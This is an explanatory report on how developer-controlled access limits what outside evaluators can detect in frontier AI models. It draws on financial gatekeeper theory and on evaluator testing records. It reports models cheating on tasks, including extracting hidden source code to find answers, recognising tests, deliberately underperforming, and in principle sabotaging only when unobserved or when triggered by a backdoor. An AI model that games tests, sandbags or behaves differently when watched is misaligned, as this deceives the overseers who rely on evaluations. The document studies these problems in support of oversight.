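# Developer-controlled access and what outside AI evaluators can detect

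## What does gatekeeper theory ask of an AI evaluator?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, usually called frontier models, often invite outside evaluators to test them before release. These evaluators are separate from the developer and test a model or review the developer's own assessment of its risks. Much of this testing looks for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. Developers use the results to judge whether a model is safe to deploy and to reassure governments, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Developers also decide who gets access to a model and in what form, a point that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws from earlier research.

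The best-known outside evaluators are private research groups and government institutes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether they might take actions no human intended. Apollo Research described its aim to serve as an external auditor in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for serious risks to security and public safety. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under agreements with developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on pandemic prevention, tests how much models can help with dangerous biology.

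Legal scholars have studied a similar arrangement in finance for decades. A company pays an outsider to check its claims, and courts and lawmakers must decide when the outsider should be liable for missing something. The scholars' gatekeeper theory rests partly on an assumption about what the outsider can find.

### The auditor who refuses to sign

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main perpetrators of misconduct nor its main beneficiaries, but who might be able to prevent it. One form, which he called gatekeeper liability, applies to private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". The cooperation a gatekeeper can withhold is a service or approval the wrongdoer needs.

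An auditor is the standard example of a gatekeeper. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, notes that a publicly traded company in the United States must obtain a certified accountant's sign-off before it releases its annual report. Suppose the managers have booked sales that never took place, and the accountant finds the false entries and refuses to sign until the managers remove them. The fraud is then stopped before it reaches investors, without any action by a prosecutor.

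The usual explanation for why an auditor would turn down a paying client is reputation. An audit firm sells many companies the same thing, the public's trust in its signature, so it gains little from one client's fraud and stands to lose a great deal. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews this argument and the ways it can break down: one client's fees may grow large enough to outweigh the firm's stake in its reputation, and for many kinds of gatekeeper the market cannot reliably observe a failure even afterwards. Because of these weaknesses, scholars began to discuss liability as a supplement to reputation.

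*Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) distinguishes gatekeepers, who privately press a company to correct its report and withhold their support if it doesn't, from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities or the public. One person can be both. For example, an American auditor whose client commits illegal acts and will not correct them must resign and also disclose the acts. Cunningham adds that "there must be a gate to keep", meaning that the company must have no way to avoid the gatekeeper. In practice, companies often do have a way. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with a settlement, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor.

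### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman did not propose to make every bystander with some influence pay for other people's wrongs. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which he thought the law should compel someone to keep a gate:

1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter", so punishing the wrongdoer directly will not do the job.
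2. Private incentives to keep the gate, such as reputation, are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper "to detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

He also counted the burden on innocent parties, since a gatekeeper who fears liability will be stricter with honest clients too. Later critics doubted that anyone could establish all this in practice. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that such liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show.

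Kraakman's fourth condition, the detection condition, is that a gatekeeper must be able to discover the wrongdoing or danger at reasonable cost. Liability penalizes a gatekeeper for missing a problem, but the penalty changes the outcome only if looking harder would find more. The extra looking must also cost less than the harm it prevents.

A fraud at Aurora Foods shows what happens when this fails. Managers there allegedly deceived their auditors by disabling the accounting software and creating another set of books. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), judged that any gatekeeper would have had to spend a great deal to uncover it. Money spent beforehand on detecting such a fraud, and money spent afterwards on deciding whether the auditors were to blame, would therefore have been of negligible value to society. (Partnoy did not conclude that gatekeepers should go free. He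 proposed a form of strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, partly to end costly disputes over whether they had looked hard enough.)

Courts have had to make similar judgments about what an intermediary could know. In 1991 an American court excused the online service CompuServe for carrying an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it believed CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. Zittrain notes that screening was in fact possible. Four years later another court treated the rival service Prodigy more strictly because Prodigy did screen. Liability thus depended on whether detection was feasible, which a court could misjudge.

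What a gatekeeper can detect also depends on how well it knows the client. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", whose long and close relationship with a client lets them watch for subtler problems. Accountants and lawyers can be chaperones because they come to know the client's business from the inside. Cunningham likewise cites their easy access to information as a justification for putting duties on them. An AI evaluator has to make complicated judgments, as a chaperone does, but may know the client far less well.

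### Where AI testing departs from the audit

Langenbucher has already applied gatekeeper theory to AI, but the gatekeepers in that work check whether a company complies with the law, for example through the independent bias audits that New York City requires for hiring algorithms. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is less similar to financial gatekeeping than these compliance checks are.

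An auditor looks for a false statement, and in a fraud somebody at the company knows that it is false. A capability evaluator looks for a property of a product, and the developer itself may not know whether the product has it. A model's abilities emerge from training on large amounts of data, and people discover them by trying the model. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls the risks of frontier development novel and poorly understood, and observes that society relies heavily on developers to discover them. A completely honest developer can therefore hand over everything it has and the danger may still go unnoticed, because there is no concealed record of it to find. The evaluator has to test the model in ways that bring out the ability.

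In Kraakman's conditions, "misconduct" therefore has to become something like "danger", whether or not anyone has behaved badly. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing such risks. If that is right, punishing developers directly is a poor substitute for outside checks, and the case for those checks may be stronger than in finance.

Unlike a gatekeeper, an AI evaluator usually cannot stop a developer from releasing its model. The American government's testing scheme, set up by an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models the scheme covers, then ask participating developers to share those models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted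 partners. Officials settled the details in August but did not immediately explain how they would report results, according to Rozen in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). In September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

An evaluator can withhold its endorsement or publish what it found. METR describes its purpose as publishing research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, which is closer to Cunningham's whistleblower than to the gatekeeper. Most AI evaluators today fail Kraakman's third condition, reliable prevention. The detection condition still matters, because a law giving evaluators the power to block dangerous models would do little good if they could not tell those models from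 safe ones. Published warnings also depend on that ability.

AI evaluators also differ from traditional gatekeepers in the information they can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best current third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard in established industries, including auditors' extensive use of non-public information. An outsider who tries to get around this by probing a model without the developer's permission risks losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators can depend on developers even without taking fees from them. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies but runs its evaluations with access and free usage that those companies supply.

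"Reasonable cost" is therefore an awkward standard to apply to an AI evaluator. In Kraakman's account, the gatekeeper decides how hard to look, and the law adjusts the gatekeeper's incentives. When the developer sets the number of days, the model version and the depth of access, much of the cost of detection is outside the evaluator's control.

### What a capability test involves

Evaluators test both a model's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A model might be able to write working malware but refuse nearly every request for it, while a weaker model might readily attempt sabotage and fail. Evaluators can therefore infer little about one from a reassuring result on the other.

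Models rarely show their full ability when someone simply asks a question. Elicitation is the work of drawing it out, by better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Often the evaluator builds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A test result therefore records what a model did with a certain amount of help, and its real ability may be higher. If the test misses a danger that is present, the result is a false negative. (A false positive is the opposite mistake, overstating what the model can do.)

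It also matters which version of the model the evaluator tests. Training runs for weeks or months, and developers save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ in the knowledge they contain and the requests they refuse.

Access comes in three depths, and Charnock and colleagues use the customary names for them.

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes before it answers.
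- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment it might have produced.
- **White-box access** gives the evaluator full ability to inspect and alter the model's internal states and to train it.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, falls between grey-box and white-box access. Charnock and colleagues list it as white-box, but some developers let outsiders fine-tune through an interface that never exposes the model's internals, which is closer to grey-box.

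### Three meanings of "unable to detect"

When an evaluator reports no dangerous capability in a model that has one, people tend to say it was unable to detect the danger. They use this phrase for very different situations, which have different implications for liability.

Sometimes a test cannot reveal a danger at all. If a developer gives the evaluator an early checkpoint and the model acquires a dangerous skill in later training, no test of that checkpoint will detect the skill. A milder case arises when the evaluator can query only the public product. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a deployed model can hide the upper limit of its ability, so asking the same questions for another month may only produce more refusals. Penalizing the evaluator achieves nothing in either case, because the evaluator needs different access, which only the developer can grant.

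In other cases the test could show the danger, but not within the time and budget given. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack once in every hundred tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is roughly 10% with ten tries and 63% with a hundred, and it takes about three hundred to reach 95%. Kraakman's "reasonable cost" applies most naturally here, since three hundred tries may cost little compared with the harm at stake. But the effect of liability also depends on who chose the number of tries. If the evaluator stopped at ten to save money, the threat of liability might push it to run three hundred, but if the developer's schedule left room for only ten, the same threat might just persuade the evaluator to decline the work.

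A test can also give a result too uncertain to act on. Suppose an evaluator considers a model dangerous if it can complete half of a certain class of tasks, and the model completes 8 of the 20 on the test. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. More tasks would narrow the range, but the doubt is not always statistical. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that it underperformed for some other reason. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing the model's written reasoning can help an evaluator tell these apart. A financial auditor with this sort of doubt can withhold its signature until the company produces more records. An AI evaluator without a gate can ask for more time or deeper access, but if the developer refuses, it can only report that it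 does not know.

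## What access do outside testers get?

In most documented cases, an outside evaluator gets between three working days and three weeks with a new model before its release, and works through an interface the developer controls. Some also get the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, or part of the developer's test results. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small outside teams work inside the companies.

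### How long the tests last

Developers usually publish a report called a system card with a new model, and evaluators sometimes publish their own reports. Either may give the length of an outside test. For example, OpenAI (2025) stated in the GPT-4.5 system card that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of the model for seven days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many such statements up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research for that collection, with some spot checks and corrections. The rows below that rely only on the collection are therefore less reliable than the others, though most of its entries quote the original document. METR (2026) did not give the length of its test in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most recent model in the table.

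| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from the start date | miclchen |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
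| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
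| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR |

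Many tests are missing from the table. miclchen left out every model for which no duration was public, and warns that the rest may not represent the industry. Evaluators don't always record how long a test lasted. The list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* runs to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but gives only dates and whether the developer took part. The table also leans heavily towards two companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind used them but usually did not name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. It reports no known outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

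The length of an access period also doesn't show how much work evaluators did. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from April 2 to April 9, included a weekend. The American center's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Evaluators have to finish some time before the launch if their findings are to affect the decision. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before release. Access dates don't show how many people did the testing either, and ten people can do far more in a week than two.

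Even when counted generously, most of these windows are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5's came closest, with exactly 20 weekdays between METR's first access and the release, but it is unclear whether METR could still use the model at the end of that period.

### What testers can see

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. They sort information into four kinds: the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards.

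The information a developer shares can also be shallow or deep. For the developer's own tests, the shallowest form is a bare assertion, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller version would describe the methods and sample sizes. The fullest would include complete reports and transcripts, which would let the evaluator check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

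The dimensions affect one another. A thousand pages of documentation are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them. Deeper model access can partly make up for limited time. If the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, it needs fewer repeated attempts to estimate how often the model gets a question right. But some problems stay hidden without the right kind of access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A black-box tester is very unlikely to find one, even with the full training data.

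They combine the dimensions into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with earlier checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, the chain of thought, and the option to turn safety filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Full view and control of internal states, fine-tuning toward an objective the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
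| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions and tools, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Settings used in deployment, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, data used in safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
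| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The levels are the authors' interpretation of what the European code could mean by "appropriate" access, and a developer can combine different levels. The authors think AL2 is already feasible for frontier companies.

Few evaluators get everything in AL1. For GPT-4.5, METR had one earlier checkpoint and a subset of OpenAI's internal results, with some help in interpreting them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) later set out the company's general policy, which is to give evaluators models that are intended to be public or ready for production by default, and to provide more "when the evaluations necessitate it". For GPT-5, groups testing cyberattack and biology skills tried the model with and without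 its safeguards, and several others could read its chain of thought. By June 2026, METR had close to AL1 model access for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version with its guardrails removed and the raw chain of thought. It also received answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Government institutes have sometimes seen more of the safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and told them how the filters worked and where they were known to be weak. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of an outside evaluator piloting white-box access to a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its internal parameters private. *Frontier AI Auditing* reached a similar view the same month. When developers let evaluators read a model's reasoning, they sometimes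 shared only a fixed set of examples.

Most outside testers have no early access and must use the public product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent organizations tested Claude Fable 5 this way in 2026. Anthropic's filters screened each prompt, and the system either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The organizations reported that they could not fully evaluate the model. Some also withheld their private test questions because every user had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Evaluators have good reason to keep such questions private, since a model trained on them can score well without having the skill they test.

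### What goes wrong during a test

The time and access an evaluator has on paper can shrink once the work begins. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, lists the practical obstacles that evaluators meet:

- Developers add new settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, that break a test built on the old ones.
- Bugs in the interface appear only after a test has run for hours, and very large, slow models time out before they answer.
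- Limits on how many requests an evaluator may send are "crushingly low".
- When its servers are overloaded, a provider may substitute a weaker model, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, without telling anyone.
- The developer updates the model partway through, so the earlier results no longer apply.

Most of these access problems make a model look less capable than it is. A timeout can count as a failed task, a weaker substitute model lowers the average score, and a request limit reduces the number of attempts. The evaluator often can't correct for a substitution because it has few ways to detect one.

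Testers described some of the same problems in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Researchers often share a single access point with a usage cap, so they reach the limit quickly and can't run large tests before the release. An evaluator needs three hundred attempts to reliably catch a skill that a model shows about once in a hundred attempts. If the evaluator's share of the access point allowed twenty attempts a day, the test would take fifteen days, about twice as long as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

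The Axios report also covers difficulties that a developer could not remove just by giving testers more access. Models increasingly cheat on tests or recognize that they are being tested, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. Older tests have become too easy, and harder ones need more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said someone had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company dismissed the problem and told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself.

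### Has access widened or narrowed?

Published testing periods have not steadily lengthened. METR had 6 days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, three weeks for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The UK institute had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days for Opus 4.5, and 3 working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios didn't say how many testers or which models, but the complaint fits the published testing periods from earlier that year.

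Access has generally become deeper, at least for a few favored evaluators. The biggest change came in autumn 2026. That September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, noted that outside evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. The same month, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. People in the field call these outsiders embedded evaluators because they work within the company for a time.

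The first arrangements followed quickly:

- In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started to give employee-like access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.
- In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.
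- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them, in training, in tests and in the company's internal use.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter stay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, spent reviewing how well the company's own tests pick up behavior such as deception.

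These stays are longer than any window METR, SecureBio or the government institutes are known to have had before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluations often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The stays address this problem too. But the pilots study particular questions, mostly about propensities and the developer's own safety work, so a four-month study of whether models subvert their training does not give a biology tester more time with the next release.

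People disagree about how close outside testers' access comes to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would grant "employee level" access. Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise. Apollo Research describes its own access as "scoped".

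Meanwhile, some evaluators may have lost access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If those reports are right, the companies were excluding the government body with some of the most testing experience just as they were inviting private groups in.

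### Testing by invitation

The companies can change course like this because access is mostly voluntary. A developer may invite one evaluator but not another, or allow three weeks to test one model and three days to test the next. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Chan told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He called short windows, limited interfaces and expensive tests "downstream of this problem".

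*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same pressure more cautiously. Evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to see its next model may feel pushed to soften their conclusions or avoid findings that would put that cooperation at risk. The Axios report doesn't name a developer that cut off a tester over an unwelcome result, but such pressure would be hard to observe because it would mainly affect what evaluators decided not to investigate or publish.

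An audit firm with many clients can survive losing one, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of frontier developers to study, so losing access to one could end a large part of its work. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes one source of influence, but the evaluator still depends on developers for access.

Contracts give developers more direct control. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to submit their research for written approval before publishing it, and treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on non-public information. Under these terms, an evaluator would need the developer's permission to warn the public before a release,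 when the warning could still affect the decision.

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that no single group could win alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others founded in December 2025, published an open letter in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, narrower non-disclosure agreements, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The letter has no legal force, but some of its terms have begun to appear in individual agreements. Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

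## How much can a tester find in a few days?

In a few days, a team with a ready-made test can usually find out whether a new model often does something dangerous in situations the team already knows how to simulate. The team will probably miss rare behavior, and it has no time to build a test for a danger that its existing ones don't cover. Preparing a test and interpreting the results take much longer than running the model.

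### The steps of an evaluation

METR's standard test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. Staff first connect to the model. If it is unreleased, they have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. They then try the model on a few practice tasks, choose a scaffold, and adjust it until the model stops failing for irrelevant reasons. In the main test, the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all.

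In theory, those runs take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart. Next, staff and automated tools search the transcripts for runs in which the model cheated. Several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores before the final analysis. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. A team with three working days could perhaps finish the runs, but would have only two days for everything else.

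Reading the transcripts can change the result enormously. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust, and it judged the model's abilities partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and from the long-term trend.

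Faulty tasks cause smaller errors. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and staff spent some of that time reading failed runs. Some tasks were ambiguous or required tools the model did not have. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, its estimate rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure was biased because staff had looked for faults only in failed runs.

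Even with two weeks, METR couldn't finish comparing scaffolds to see whether a different one would have brought out more ability, because infrastructure problems kept it from running the alternatives on exactly the same tasks. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a custom scaffold or rerun failed tests. They conclude that such evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

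An evaluator with little time still does the main runs, because there is no result without them, but cuts the preparation beforehand and the checking afterwards. As a result, broken tasks that weren't fixed can make a model look weaker than it is, and unnoticed cheating can make it look stronger.

Developers also need time before a release to interpret outside testers' results and act on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to disclose how long their safety teams had to interpret test results. It treats a period of only hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management.

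### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Apollo Research briefly tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo decided that it could not responsibly offer a conclusion. It had received an early checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and another the following Monday, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

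Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote. Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model very often speculated that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) later explained that a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo thought it could learn little more about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which the summary does not describe. It expected those experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It also asked readers not to treat its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

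Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of more than a dozen model releases since 2024, and Opus 4.6 is the only one it declined to assess. Apollo did report on GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. In September 2025, Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but still found evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming.

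In both of those cases Apollo found something. A model that completes a sabotage task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Good behavior is weaker evidence if the model suspects that someone is watching, and Opus 4.6 had mostly behaved well in Apollo's tests. Apollo does sometimes publish reassuring results, as it did a month later when it reported low rates of deception and sabotage in GPT-5.4. It apparently thought that reassurance about Opus 4.6 would have been worth too little.

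The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported finding no sabotage of safety research in the three working days it had to test an early snapshot of the same model, Opus 4.6. It gave several warnings about how much its tests could show. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, which may be one reason the institute was more willing to report a result.

Unlike an auditor's refusal to sign, Apollo's decision blocked nothing. Anthropic described the engagement as inconclusive, published Apollo's explanation and released the model.

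### How many clean runs rule out a rare behavior?

Three hundred runs reliably catch a behavior that occurs in one run out of a hundred, but are far too few to reliably catch rarer ones. If a behavior occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 runs a day, which is roughly the rate METR could reach if nothing broke.

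| How often the behavior occurs | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 | About 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 | 30 days |

The same formula shows how much a clean result can rule out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. With that bound, a model used for a million tasks could still misbehave up to about 10,000 times.

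Very rare failures are also hard to tell apart from faults in the test. METR gives this as one reason it doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. Such an estimate would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort it.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used roughly 770 different opening instructions three times each, for a total of about 2,400 conversations. If some behavior never appeared in 2,400 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.12%. But if the behavior depended entirely on the opening instruction, repeating an instruction would add nothing, so the audit would be equivalent to about 770 runs and the bound would be about 0.4%.

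A more serious problem is that *p* may differ between the test and real use. When the UK institute reported no sabotage by Opus 4.6, it warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught, or wait for some other trigger. Suppose a model sabotages one in a thousand tasks that it believes are real and none that it believes are tests, and one simulation in fifty convinces it. The rate in the test is then one in 50,000, and the evaluator needs about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any sabotage. If no simulation convinces the model, the evaluator will see no sabotage however many runs it does.

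Anthropic found a milder example in a small pilot in which an automated tester gave Claude Opus 4.6 control of a simulated desktop computer with ordinary office programs. The tester got the model to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse in this setting that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, already on the market, behaved similarly. Thousands more text conversations might have revealed less than this pilot, but someone had to think of the new setting and build it, and outside testers rarely have time for that in a short testing period.

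### When a short test is enough

Evaluators can build on earlier work when they test a new model. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 followed months of such work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant in an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. The institute had already used these methods on four models. UK AISI says it has since expanded the tests and used them on unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

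A test lasting a few days finds the most when the behavior is common and an older model is available for comparison. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of the institute's interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. A difference that large would be obvious after a hundred interactions with each model.

A quick test is also more useful when the model is far below the level that would cause concern. METR estimated a time horizon of under three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and even its worst-case projection for the following six months was about 13 hours. It thought a model would need to exceed 20 hours to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering, so an error of an hour or two would not have changed its conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol left much less room for error because, even with cheating counted as failure, the plausible range extended to 40 hours.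 METR now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the same quick test becomes less useful as models improve.

Developers' own tests have the same problem. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in one of Anthropic's standard cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic said its current tests could no longer track progress in this area. Its staff had also seen signs of abilities that the tests did not capture. An outside evaluator with similar tests could run them all in an afternoon and still not know how dangerous the model was.

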